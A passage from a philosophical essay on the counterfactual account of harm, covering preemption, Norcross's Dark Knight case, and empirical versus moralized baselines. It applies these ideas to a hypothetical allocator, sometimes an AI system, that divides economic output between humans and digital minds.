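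Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, discuss a case where it is crucial what the agent would otherwise have done. Phil asks Bobby Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If he hadn't, Knight would have given Phil correct directions. But if Knight had done nothing, Phil would have gone into the wrong building, where Knight's brother would have choked him. The ordinary counterfactual account implies that Knight harmed Phil, while Immerman's account implies that he didn't. Johansson and Risberg find the case fairly persuasive against Immerman, but they admit that his verdict is not obviously unacceptable, because Phil was already on his way to the brother.

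Johansson and Risberg think a simpler objection to Immerman's account is much stronger. Suppose Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that the song harmed Brian. Similarly, if an allocator with no rival cut human income by 1,500 units and at the same moment gave humans a separate grant of 50, the account would imply that the grant harmed them. Johansson and Risberg consider several amendments to the account and reject them all.

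In a 2019 paper that Immerman quotes, Johansson and Risberg argue that the preemption problem recurs even in versions of the counterfactual account designed to avoid it. They take this to suggest that we should abandon the account instead of modifying it again. As a diagnosis, Carlson and colleagues say that to harm someone is to affect their well-being negatively, and they doubt that facts about what would have happened can capture what that means.

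### Holding B's inaction fixed

Causal models offer a different solution, because they allow us to hold some variables at their actual values while changing others. A model of the rival-allocator case needs three variables: whether A cuts, whether B cuts, and how much humans receive. B cuts only if A hasn't already done so. Ignoring the one-day delay, the model gives these results:

| Situation | A cuts | B cuts | Units a year |
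|---|---|---|---:|
| What happened | Yes | No | 500 |
| A doesn't cut, and B responds | No | Yes | 500 |
| A doesn't cut, and we hold B's inaction fixed | No | No | 2,000 |

The last row satisfies condition AC2 in the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, so A's cut caused the loss. If the default is 2,000 units, the cut harmed humans by 1,500. Beckers and colleagues similarly think that a military drone harms refugees if it bombs their camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

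B's order fails the test because humans still have 500 units if we hold A's cut fixed and remove the order. Unlike plural harm, the definition therefore distinguishes the allocator that took the units from the one that arrived too late. It also allows a finer distinction for a cut to 510 units, which would harm humans but not strictly harm them, because it would leave them with more than B actually would have.

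The solution doesn't work for overdetermination. If A and B cut at the same moment, holding B's actual behaviour fixed means that B still cuts, so humans are left with 500 units whatever A does. Neither cut passes the test alone, but the two together do, so the verdict is much like Feit's.

One might object that the situation in the last row of the table would never have happened, since B stayed inactive only because A had acted. Petersson argues more generally that a better theory of causation can't save the counterfactual account of harm. For example, David Lewis suggested that something can cause an event just by affecting when or how it occurs. On this view, A caused humans' loss, because a loss on Tuesday would have been slightly different from the loss on Monday. But a loss on Tuesday would have left humans better off only by the extra day.

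Beckers and colleagues can accept this point, because their definition requires A to have caused an outcome below the default, not to have left humans worse off than they would otherwise have been. A could still escape a finding of harm by arguing that B's order had lowered the default to 500 units.

Other philosophers have tried to connect an event to a loss without relying on what would have happened otherwise. Eli Pitcovski bases an account of harm on explanation. Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024), in *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, ask whether an event can explain a state's absence only if the state would have been present without the event, and argue that the account has problems either way. If so, A's cut doesn't explain why humans lack the 2,000 units, since they would have lacked them anyway. If not, the account needs another test for what explains the units'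 absence.

Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that such cases show that grounding matters to harm, and that philosophers have overlooked this. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first, as a wall is coloured in virtue of being red. According to Thieme, no version of the counterfactual account meets this challenge, and the paper defends a new account that gives grounding a role. The idea could help with the rival allocators. Because A's rule is the one in force on Wednesday, humans' income is 500 units in virtue of that rule, whatever B would have done.

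### Loss, cause and reasons

Unruh's distinction between suffering harm and being harmed by someone also applies here. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* treats the first as a question about well-being and the second as a question about responsibility. A's excuse that B was about to act anyway adds a question about reasons, which is whether A should still have held back.

Humans plainly suffered a loss, since their income fell from 2,000 units a year to 500. A second allocator, B, would have made the same cut a day later, on Tuesday, but that doesn't make the loss any smaller or change the fact that A, not B, caused it.

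A's reasons for holding back depend partly on what B would have done. If B was certain to act and A couldn't stop it, holding back would have gained humans only 4 units. This part of A's excuse is correct, but A is unlikely to have been certain. If there was a 10 percent chance that B would relent, holding back would have gained humans an average of 150 units a year, more than the whole economy produced at the start of the standard case.

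A may also have had reasons that don't depend on how much humans would have gained. If the 2,000 units belonged to humans, A had a reason not to take them even if B was about to, just as a thief has a reason not to take an unlocked bicycle that someone else will steal. Petersson, who keeps the ordinary counterfactual account, also thinks there can be grounds for criticizing an act and holding someone responsible for it even when it doesn't straightforwardly harm anyone.

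A regulator's main concern is which acts it can prevent. Stopping only A would give humans one day of higher income, and stopping only B would give them nothing. Stopping both would give them 1,500 units a year. A regulator that assessed each allocator separately would find almost no reason to restrain either, so it has to consider their acts together, even if plural harm fails as a definition of harm.

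## Allocators that create the alternative they cite

In the standard case, the allocator defends its decision by saying, "Had we not given humans 500, we would have given them 50, so we benefited them." If the claim about the 50 is true, the counterfactual account supports this defence, because the 5 percent rule left humans 450 units better off. But the worse alternative here comes from the allocator's own plans, whereas an allocator with a rival can at least say that someone else would have made the cut.

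### Knight's self-restraint

*Harming In Context* (Norcross 2005) introduced an example that later writers call Dark Knight. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach famous for his temper, feels slighted by a philosopher named Phil and chokes him. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and choking Phil is how he applies what he learned. If he hadn't choked Phil, he would have dismembered him. Dismemberment is worse than choking, so the counterfactual account implies that Knight benefited Phil.

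Bradley objects, in a passage Hanna quotes, that people could then turn painful acts into benefits "merely by becoming a rage-filled lunatic". Eggleston (2025) generalizes the point in *Some Acts Really Harm*. The more malevolent someone is, the more likely they would otherwise have done something worse, so more of their cruel acts count as benefits. Conversely, a benevolent person's gifts tend to count as harms, because that person would probably have done something even kinder.

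Similarly, an allocator that gives humans 500 units could raise its supposed benefit from 450 to 490 by cutting its fallback plan from 50 units to 10, without giving anyone anything more.

Plural harm doesn't help here, since the dismemberment never happens. Hanna notes that Feit's version also implies that the choking benefits Phil overall.

### Comparing acts of the same type

Hanna revises the counterfactual account so that a free act harms someone overall if and only if they would have been better off in the closest world where the agent doesn't freely perform an act of that type. Choking and dismembering are both ways of hurting Phil, and Knight could have done neither. In the closest world where Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil, Phil is unhurt, so the choking harmed him.

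The result depends on how we sort acts into types. Knight also intended to restrain himself. If we classify the choking as an act of restraint, the closest world without such an act is one where he dismembers Phil, so the choking is a benefit again. Hanna therefore sorts acts by the agent's more fundamental intentions, those with priority in their motivation. Knight's intention to hurt Phil explains what he did, what he would otherwise have done, and why he didn't restrain himself completely.

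An allocator that gives humans 500 units could likewise describe this as restraint because it could have given 50. That comparison is wrong if the allocator's fundamental intention was to keep as much as possible from humans, since giving either amount would be a way of acting on that intention.

The right comparison is harder to identify. If Knight stops trying to hurt Phil, Phil is left alone, but an allocator that stops trying to keep resources from humans still has to divide 10,000 units somehow. It might carry out the published plan, or it might dither, like Clark with his $50 bill. So Hanna's revision gives a good reason to reject the allocator's claim of a 450-unit benefit, but it doesn't show that the allocator did 1,500 units of harm.

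In Immerman's counterexample to Hanna's revision, Knight chokes Phil to hurt him, but also has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If Knight hadn't been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by hitting him with the bat, which would have been worse for Phil than the choking. The revision therefore implies that the choking didn't harm Phil. It could likewise imply that an allocator doesn't harm humans by keeping them poor out of greed, if the allocator would otherwise have kept them even poorer in the belief that hardship is good for them.

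#### Agents that can't control themselves

Hanna makes an exception for agents who lack control. If rage has overcome Knight and he can only stop himself from dismembering Phil by choking him, the choking benefits Phil. Hanna compares this to someone who is turning into the Hulk, a comic-book monster, and locks you in a basement to keep you safe. He has to be rough with you, but he has still done you a favour.

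In another of Hanna's cases, Knight will refrain from stealing Phil's life savings only if he kicks Phil first. If Knight can't control what he will do later, the kick benefits Phil. But if he is simply unwilling to leave the savings alone without kicking Phil, his fundamental intention is to steal or kick, and the kick harms Phil.

When an institution says that its policy allowed only two payments, it may be unable to give more or merely unwilling. Suppose a board adopts a rule that permits human shares of 5 percent or 0.5 percent. If the board can repeal the rule by a vote, it is merely unwilling to give more. If officials who can't change the rule choose 5 percent, they benefit humans, and any complaint about the missing 1,500 units should go to the board.

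The same distinction applies to an AI system whose software permits only two payments. The system can't give humans 2,000 units, but its developers could have let it. A harder case is a system that can carry out any division but whose training ensures that it will give 50 if it doesn't give 500. The training may have removed its other options, or only determined its preferences. Hanna's revision assumes that free agents could have acted otherwise, and Hanna accepts that if this is false, the original account needs no revision. Whether or not such a system counts as free, we can ask whether its developers harmed humans by training it that way.

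Criminal law has a similar problem. Someone might provoke an attack so that they can injure the attacker and plead self-defence. The blow may be defensive when considered alone, but the person who struck it deliberately created the need for it.

### Letting the conversation choose

Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from Dark Knight. On his view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and the conversation in which we assess the act helps determine which alternative is appropriate. Eggleston recounts an example in which Norcross's father writes a will leaving Norcross half the estate, when without a will Norcross would have inherited all of it. It may be true that the will harmed Norcross when the conversation is about his plans to invest the whole estate, and that it benefited him when the conversation is about how badly he has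 treated his father and how he deserves nothing.

Similarly, people discussing the published plan could truly say that the 5 percent rule harmed humans, while officials choosing between two draft budgets could truly say that it benefited humans. This seems to help the allocator, because according to Eggleston, how much the speakers are thinking about an alternative is a major influence on whether it is the appropriate one. An allocator can make people think about 50 units by repeatedly mentioning that figure.

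But Norcross (2025) argues in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that moral concerns also affect which alternative is appropriate. In another example, a scientist lets a visitor press one of a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If the visitor presses nothing, a victim suffers agony. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it entirely. She presses 99. Norcross thinks that in almost any conversation the appropriate comparison is button 0, because pressing it was just as easy and safe.

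Eggleston asks what happens if we add more buttons, some of which cause worse pain than pressing nothing. Adding worse options shouldn't turn a harm into a benefit, and Norcross replies that button 0 would still be the appropriate comparison. By the same reasoning, an allocator can't make its allocation less harmful by drafting crueler budgets. But giving humans 2,000 units is harder than pressing a different button, because it leaves 1,500 fewer for digital minds, whose claims may be strong. People who agree about the buttons could therefore disagree about whether 2,000 is the appropriate comparison.

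Immerman argues that if dismemberment is an appropriate alternative once someone has mentioned it, Norcross's view implies that Knight didn't harm Phil, and that if it isn't, Norcross has to explain why not. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, also argues that the appropriate alternative is difficult to specify. Norcross can appeal to our moral concerns to specify it, but then we need to make a moral judgement before we can say whether anyone was harmed.

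Norcross accepts this and holds that the proper role for harm in fundamental moral thinking is "basically, none". Once we know that pressing 99 was the second-worst thing the visitor could do, and that she could have pressed 0 without any loss to herself, we learn nothing more of moral importance by calling her act a harm or a benefit. This is convincing when we have a complete list of options. But the allocator lists only 500 and 50, so someone has to decide whether that list is complete.

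### What would have happened without the allocator

Another way to exclude the 50 is to compare the allocation with a world in which the allocator is absent. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) uses a baseline of this kind in a theory that bases morality on a bargain among self-interested people. Gauthier argues that the starting point for bargaining must exclude anything that people gain by worsening the situation of others. He therefore rejects starting from the threat point, which is what each side would get if both carried out their threats. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that this rules out making people worse off than they would expect to be in the agent's absence, but does not rule out failing to make them better off. Phil would have been better off if Knight had been absent, so by this test Knight worsened Phil's situation.

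Suppose the allocator is an AI system whose work produced the growth, and that humans would have had 150 units without it. Giving them 500 would leave them 350 better off than they would have been without the system. Giving them 50 would leave them 100 worse off, so on Gauthier's view the allocator can't use 50 as a neutral baseline. It also can't lower the baseline by planning to give even less, because its plans don't affect what would have happened without it.

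The same baseline permits a very unequal result, though. An allocator that gave humans 151 of the 10,000 units wouldn't have worsened their situation. Gauthier's baseline determines where bargaining should start, but not how to divide the 9,850 units of growth.

The effect of removing the allocator also depends on when it is removed. If the AI system had never existed, there would have been little growth. If it had disappeared in year 29, most of the growth would already have happened, and someone else would have divided the proceeds. Similarly, if the allocator is a committee that controls wealth other people produced, the wealth would exist without the committee and someone else would have divided it. Humans might then have received the planned 2,000 units.

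Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, thinks the baseline should be a world where the parties fail to reach an agreement, not one where they never meet. In the standard case, this could make 50 units the baseline again. If humans refuse 500 units and the allocator then imposes 50, the baseline comes from the allocator's own threat.

#### When the allocator does nothing

Eggleston defends comparing an act with the agent's absence and with the agent's inactivity, and accepts that pressing button 99 benefits the victim, but adds that calling it a benefit gives the visitor little credit, since she could easily have prevented all the pain. Norcross points out that the two comparisons can disagree. If a bystander would have pressed button 0 in the visitor's absence, pressing 99 leaves the victim worse off than if the visitor had been absent but better off than if the visitor had done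 nothing. The comparisons disagree in the same way for an allocator that drove out a more generous competitor.

Eggleston supports these comparisons with a case in which a man called Vincent will enjoy extreme pleasure unless someone presses a button. Angela presses one that slightly reduces the pleasure, which seems to harm him even though he still has a very good time. By the same reasoning, an allocator that designs the payment system can choose its own baseline. If 2,000 units go to humans automatically unless the allocator intervenes, intervening to pay only 500 harms them by 1,500. If humans get nothing until the allocator approves a payment, any payment benefits them.

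Immerman's account compares an act with doing nothing to the person affected, so it has a related difficulty with neglect. If Bob adopts a dog and then neglects it, the dog seems no worse off than if he had done nothing to it. Immerman replies that the neglect can be a failure to benefit the dog and still be very bad, partly because Bob took on an obligation to care for it. An allocator that made humans dependent on its payments could have a similar obligation, even if stopping the payments counted as doing nothing.

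### The car and the hospital

Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. The maker's safety standard allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to react to an alert, but the crash is eight seconds away. The maker has therefore programmed the car to choose between doing nothing and steering into the safety fence. It hits the fence and injures Bob. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries.

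Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the stationary car and returned to his lane. If the model includes only the maker's two options, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he could have swerved as he says, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't determine whether Bob or the maker is right about including that option.

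In the standard case, with a default of 2,000 units, giving humans 500 likewise does no harm if the only alternative is 50. It strictly harms them once we restore the option of giving 2,000. Whether that option was available is easier to check than Bob's claim about his driving, since the economy produced 10,000 units and we can find out whether the allocator was free to spend 2,000 of them on humans.

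Not every option we can imagine belongs in the model. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from Shiffrin, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while rescuing her from a fast-moving river. Whether Veronica could have rescued Betty without breaking her arm depends on facts such as the strength of the current. If Veronica had made it a rule to pull people out by the arm, that wouldn't show that a gentler rescue was impossible.

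Beckers and colleagues raise the same issue by imagining a hospital that uses an AI system to examine brain scans and decide whether to recommend surgery. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so we should compare the death only with outcomes that were possible under that policy.

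The hospital has a better excuse than the allocator because its policy benefits patients as a group. If the system misses 20 of every 1,000 operable tumours and human doctors miss 50, the hospital has good reason to use the system. But some of the 20 patients whose tumours it misses might have lived if a human had examined their scans. The benefit to other patients could justify the harm to these patients, but it doesn't mean they weren't harmed.

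Policies can still be useful baselines. Richens and colleagues suggest standard clinical policy as the natural baseline for negligent medical decisions. This works partly because a doctor accused of negligence usually didn't write the standard. If the baseline were each doctor's own habits, a consistently careless doctor would never be counted as doing harm.

### Real and self-imposed limits

These cases suggest that an option belongs on an agent's list if the agent could have brought it about by deciding to. A shortage of resources or someone else's decision can remove an option, but the agent's own reluctance can't, nor can a rule the agent is able to repeal. If the agent removed the option by an earlier act, we should leave it off the list for the later decision but include it when we assess the earlier act.

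| Why humans didn't get 2,000 units | Was giving them 2,000 an option? |
|---|---|
| The whole economy produced only 1,000 | No |
| A legislature that the allocator doesn't control capped the human share at 5 percent | No |
| The allocator's own rule, which it can repeal, allows only 500 or 50 | Yes |
| The allocator would have refused | Yes |
| In year 20, the allocator signed contracts that it can't break | Yes in year 20, no in year 30 |
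| Developers limited an AI allocator to two payments | Yes for the developers, no for the system |

The test is less clear for binding commitments, because a commitment can create the resources that it later prevents the allocator from sharing with humans. Suppose investors would fund growth to 10,000 units of output only if the allocator promised 95 percent of it to others. Humans would then get 500 units. Without the promise, output would be 1,000 units, and a 20 percent share would give humans 200. The allocator imposed this limit on itself, but it never had the option of giving humans 20 percent of 10,000, and the promise left them 300 units better off. To use this defence, the allocator would need evidence that investors wouldn't have accepted less than 95 percent. If they would have accepted 90 percent, humans could have had 1,000 units.

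An allocator may also be able to break its commitments by paying compensation. If it could cancel its contracts in year 30 for 300 units, taken from the human share, it could still give humans 1,700. We might count this as an option it had, or we might say the price was too high. The test has no threshold for deciding when a price is too high.

Cases where an allocator predicts its own misconduct are also difficult. Suppose that in year 20 the allocator expects that it will give humans only 50 units in year 30, so it signs an agreement that guarantees them 500. If a new board or a different AI system will make the later decision, the allocator is protecting humans from someone else. If the same agent will make it and could decide to be more generous, the allocator resembles Knight when he is willing to spare Phil's savings only if he can kick Phil. There may be no sharp line between these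 cases, since a board can replace its members one at a time and developers can retrain an AI system gradually.

Even a sincere prediction supports only part of the allocator's defence. It gives the allocator a good reason to guarantee humans something in year 20, because 500 units are better than 50. But an allocator that could sign an agreement guaranteeing 500 could probably have signed one guaranteeing 2,000, and the prediction doesn't explain why it chose 500.

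## Empirical and moralized baselines

An allocator that could have given humans 2,000 units could usually also have given them 1,000 or 9,000, so we can't tell from its options alone which one to compare with the 500 it chose. An empirical baseline depends only on facts, such as what humans had before, what usually happens or what would have happened otherwise. A moralized baseline depends on what humans are entitled to, or on what others ought to do for them. The 150 units that humans would have without digital minds are an empirical baseline. The 2,000 units in the published plan are an empirical baseline if we treat the plan as a forecast, but a moralized one if we treat it as a statement of what humans are owed.

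### Threats and offers

Nozick drew a distinction of this kind in a 1969 article on coercion. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that we need a baseline to tell them apart, and that Nozick considered both the normally expected course of events and the morally required one. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat on either baseline, because people don't normally get shot for keeping their wallets and it would be wrong to shoot them for it.

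In one of Nozick's examples, an owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner shouldn't own or beat the slave. Similarly, suppose an allocator has paid humans 50 units every year and now proposes to pay 500 if they give up their votes. This looks generous compared with its usual payments, but if humans are entitled to 2,000 units anyway, the allocator is threatening to withhold most of what it owes them.

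Nozick's solution is to use as the baseline whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather live in a world without beatings, so he faces a threat. The rule works in his case because the owner has no legitimate claim to beat him. Kiener notes that critics object to giving the recipient's preferences this role. The objection is stronger when two parties want the same resources, because humans and digital minds would each prefer the baseline that gives them more.

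A baseline of what normally happens can also mislead us in the opposite direction. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than under his usual prices, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

### Setbacks and wrongs

Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) distinguishes harm as setting back people's interests from harm as wronging them, usually by violating their rights. A new bakery that competes fairly may set back an established baker's interests without wronging him. In Perry's pirouette example, breaking the promise wrongs someone without setting back any interest.

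Feinberg concluded that the harms the state may use criminal law to prevent are setbacks to interests that are also wrongs. On this view, the old baker isn't entitled to have the state close his rival, however much money he loses.

People who argue about a small human share can easily misunderstand each other if they use "harm" in different senses. "Humans have five times what they had" is a good answer to someone who says that the allocator set back human interests, but not to someone who says that it kept what belonged to humans. Likewise, showing that humans were entitled to 2,000 units doesn't show that their lives have become worse.

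### The dispute over global poverty

The philosophers Thomas Pogge and Mathias Risse had a similar dispute about people whose incomes had risen while the gap between them and richer people widened. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge argued that citizens of rich countries harm the global poor by imposing an unjust economic order on them. If so, those citizens have a duty to stop harming them, which many people consider stricter than a duty to help.

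Risse (2005), in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, replied that the global order had greatly benefited the poor. The share of people living on less than a dollar a day, adjusted for prices, fell from 75 percent in 1820 to slightly more than 20 percent by the time Risse wrote. Between 1950 and 1999, income per person in developing countries rose from $1,093 to $3,100 in 1990 dollars, and life expectancy from 44 to 64 years.

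The gap between rich and poor had grown as well. Risse puts it at about 3 to 1 in 1820, 60 to 1 in 1960 and 74 to 1 in 1997. But the later figures use market exchange rates. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, the gap was only 7 to 1 in 1960 and then fell to about 6 to 1. So whether the poor were still falling further behind the rich depended on the measure. How far humans fall behind in the standard case can depend on the measure too. If a unit buys much more of what humans need than of what digital minds need, a 5 percent share of output overstates how far humans have fallen behind.

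#### Risse's three benchmarks

Risse tests the claim of harm against three benchmarks that he attributes to Pogge. By the historical benchmark, the poor have gained enormously over both the last 200 years and the last 50. Risse admits that the time horizon matters, since sub-Saharan Africa had made progress over 200 years but not over the last 20. One objection is that African Americans were better off under the Jim Crow segregation laws than under slavery, yet those laws still harmed them. Risse replies that under Jim Crow one group kept another in an inferior position within a single society, and that nobody has identified a comparable continuing evil in the global order.

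Another benchmark is a world in which Europeans never conquered other continents. Risse thinks we know nothing about how such a world would have turned out. African states might have used their natural resources to become rich, or wars might have stopped them. Researchers can compare countries inside the World Trade Organization with similar countries outside it, but they have no other world to compare with ours. The 150 units in the standard case have the same weakness, because if digital minds spread through the whole economy, economists will have no comparable economy without them to observe.

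The remaining benchmark is fairness, which Risse describes as a comparison with a state of nature where resources are fairly distributed. He objects that this comparison can show that things are not as they should be, but not who is to blame. That leaves history as the only benchmark he thinks we can make sense of, and by that benchmark the global order has benefited the poor.

In a companion paper, *How Does the Global Order Harm the Poor?* (2005), Risse argues that the global order does harm the poor in one way, provided that economic progress depends mainly on the quality of institutions.

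#### Pogge's reply

Pogge (2005), in *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties*, replies that none of these is his baseline. He asks whether people now living in rich countries harm people now living in poverty through the recent design of global institutions, so the history of the state system before about 1980 matters little to his argument. He compares the present order with feasible alternatives. If a different design would avoid most severe poverty, he argues, the present design is unjust, and those who impose it harm the poor. Because people disagree about justice, he requires only that institutions fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible.

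Pogge argues that a history of improvement doesn't weaken the complaint. He imagines Americans in 1845 defending slavery by pointing to progress. Even if slaves had been a shrinking share of the population, eaten better than their parents and been whipped less often, they would have had the same claim to freedom. Pogge adds that rising average incomes make severe poverty harder to excuse, because poverty becomes easier to avoid.

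Averages can also hide what happens to individuals. A revised version of the reply, *Baselines for Determining Harm*, gives World Bank figures for people living on less than two dollars a day. Their share of the world's population fell from 50 percent in 1987 to 39 percent in 2004, but their number rose slightly, from 2,497 million to 2,505 million.

An adequate life for all humans takes 80 units, which was 80 percent of output at the start of the standard case and is 0.8 percent thirty years later. Under Pogge's baseline, an allocator that then gave humans only 60 units would deserve very strong condemnation, because it would have almost no excuse. But it gives them 500, which satisfies the minimal standard as long as the units reach everyone. They might not if a few rich humans kept nearly all of them. If the units do reach everyone, someone who wants to use Pogge's method to defend a claim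 to 2,000 units needs a more demanding account of justice, which many people who accept the minimal standard will reject.

#### Harming or failing to help?

Patten (2005), in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, argues that even the minimal standard is less modest than it looks. Pogge could mean that a just order has fair rules for trade and finance. Rich countries plausibly harm the poor if they use their bargaining power to impose unfair rules. But fair rules would leave much poverty in place, because poverty also depends on what governments do at home. Alternatively, Pogge could mean that in a just order nobody avoidably falls below a minimum. Ending harm would then end avoidable poverty by definition, but only because failing to help would count as harming, which Patten calls an exercise in relabeling.

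Patten illustrates the difficulty with two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade under fair rules. Some citizens of Poor fall below the minimum. Rich could raise them above it by accepting Poor's tariffs without imposing its own, and the wealthy citizens of Poor could do so through domestic reforms. A baseline based only on outcomes implies that Rich is harming the poor citizens, even though the wealthy citizens of Poor may be the ones failing in their duty. The same difficulty would arise if a few humans hoarded the 500 units. The allocator could help everyone else by allocating more, but we couldn't say that it had harmed them without first deciding whether it had a duty to feed them.

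Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, traces the problem to an ambiguity. The duty not to take part in institutions that kill people gets its force from the duty not to kill, while the duty not to take part in institutions that fail to rescue people gets its force from the weaker duty to rescue. Pogge therefore needs to show that global institutions generate poverty, not only that they fail to prevent it. Similarly, critics of the 5 percent rule would need to show that it takes units from humans, not only that it fails to give them more. The critics and the allocator disagree about whether the rule takes units from humans.

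### Taking what nobody owns

Some of the resources behind future growth, such as sunlight in space, may have no owner yet. John Locke held that people can acquire unowned things by working on them, at least if they leave "enough and as good" for others. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) adopts a weaker condition, usually called the Lockean proviso, which says that taking something must not leave other people worse off than if it had stayed unowned and they could still use it. Under this condition, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common ingredients may sell it at a high price, because the drug would not otherwise exist.

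Suppose digital minds take all the unowned energy sites and use them to produce most of the 10,000 units. If humans would have had 150 units had the sites stayed unowned, an allocation of 500 easily satisfies the proviso. Even 151 units would satisfy both the proviso and Gauthier's baseline, so the two are equally undemanding here.

Cohen (1985), in *Nozick on Appropriation*, objects that Nozick compares the outcome with only one alternative. In Cohen's example, A and B both live off land that neither owns. A takes all of it and pays B to work there. A organizes the work so well that both get more than before, but A gains much more than B. B is no worse off than if the land had stayed unowned, so Nozick's proviso allows this. But B might have taken the land first. If B is as good an organizer as A, B would then have had the larger gain, so B is much worse off than if B had taken the land.

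Cohen also questions the assumption that the land starts out unowned. A and B might own it jointly, so that neither may use it without the other's consent. B could then refuse to let A take it over except on much better terms. If humans had such a veto over the energy sites and used it to obtain half the gain from cooperation, they would receive their 150 units plus half of the other 9,850, or 5,075 in all.

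Joint ownership has a serious drawback, because if billions of people owned the whole world together and each had a veto, nobody could pick an apple without everyone's permission. But Cohen doesn't need joint ownership to be the right view, only a possible one that Nozick has to rule out. A baseline that looks empirical can depend on a moral judgement. The facts determine what B would have if the land stayed unowned, but whether to compare B's situation with that world or with one where B shares in the ownership is a moral question.

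### Does the argument from harm go in a circle?

People might hope to use harm to decide how much humans should receive, reasoning that if a small share harms humans, they are due a larger one. A simple argument suggests that this can't work:

- A claim of harm needs a baseline.
- Empirical baselines depend on arbitrary or manipulable facts.
- Moralized baselines presuppose a theory of fair shares.
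- So harm can't independently settle what share humans are due.

#### Does harm need a baseline?

Non-comparative accounts of harm, such as Shiffrin's, are a good objection to the claim that harm always requires a comparison. But they are of little use to humans with 500 units, who have far more than they need and can only complain that their share is small by comparing it with a larger one.

#### Are empirical baselines arbitrary?

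Some facts are hard to manipulate. The slave owner can beat a slave daily so that a day without a beating looks like a favour, but nobody can change what humans held in a past year. Different empirical baselines may also agree. In the standard case, the baseline for humans is below 500 units whether it is set by the past, a world without digital minds or the allocator's stated alternative, so it hardly matters that the choice among them is arbitrary.

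This is the best objection to the premise, but Pogge's example of 1845 shows its limits. A slave could have been better off than in the previous year, than most other slaves, and than he would have been with any other owner. He would still have had a complaint, because each comparison was between one unjust condition and another. The premise would be stronger if it were restated as the claim that empirical baselines can incorporate injustice, whether or not anyone has manipulated them.

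One could try to avoid this by comparing the actual arrangement with every possible alternative. The legal scholar Robert Hale did something like this in 1923 when he argued that private property coerces people who don't own it, because the state will use force to keep them out. Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, replies that by this reasoning someone who declines to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Every arrangement leaves some people with fewer options than another arrangement would. If having fewer options were enough to count as harm, every division of 10,000 units would harm humans, digital minds or both.

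Zwolinski proposes identifying coercion by the facts alone and then asking how much it matters. That depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly one person controls another. For example, working for the only employer in a company town is much more troubling than choosing among many employers in a country with a safety net. We could treat shortfalls the same way, first recording that humans have 1,500 units fewer than planned and then asking what those units would have allowed them to do. This avoids deciding in advance what humans are entitled to. But the 1,500 units went to digital minds, who also have uses for them, so we would still have to decide eventually whose claim is stronger.

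#### Do moralized baselines need a theory of fair shares?

We can know that the owner shouldn't beat his slave without a theory of how to divide an economy. Pogge's minimal standard also requires only part of a theory of justice, and a law or promise can entitle someone to a certain sum whether or not that sum was fair to begin with. So the premise is false as a general claim.

A dispute about one promise can become a dispute about the whole division when other parties contest the entitlement. If the allocator promised humans 2,000 units that it owned, humans can appeal to the promise alone. If some of those units already belonged to digital minds, the allocator had no right to promise them, and we have to ask who owned what.

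Theories of coercion face the same problem. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". On moralized views, only the first employer coerces the employee, because only the first proposal is illegitimate. This matches most people's judgements, but it means we can't tell whether a proposal is illegitimate by first asking whether it is coercive. Zwolinski similarly objects that libertarians who define coercion as a violation of rights can't defend a system of property by pointing out that exchanges under it are free of coercion, because they have already assumed the property rights are just.

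#### What follows for the human share?

Patten warns that Pogge's argument could be circular, because Pogge's account of justice depends partly on whether institutions cause poverty, and his test of whether they cause it depends partly on what a just order would be like. According to Daskal, Pogge avoids this by starting from an account of justice that does not use the concept of harm. This removes the circularity, but it also makes the concept of harm less important to the argument. If justice requires the allocator to give humans 2,000 units, the allocator should do so whether or not we call the missing 1,500 a harm. Critics also cannot argue that this duty is especially strict because it is a duty not to harm, since they assumed the duty to reach the verdict of harm.

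One objection to this conclusion is that firm judgements about harm can help us choose among theories of entitlement. Most of us are more certain that slavery harmed slaves than we are of any theory of justice, so we can reject a theory of entitlement that implies otherwise. But the standard case is much less clear. People who disagree about whether humans are due 2,000 units are likely to disagree about whether giving them 500 harms them, so neither side can use its verdict as evidence against the other.

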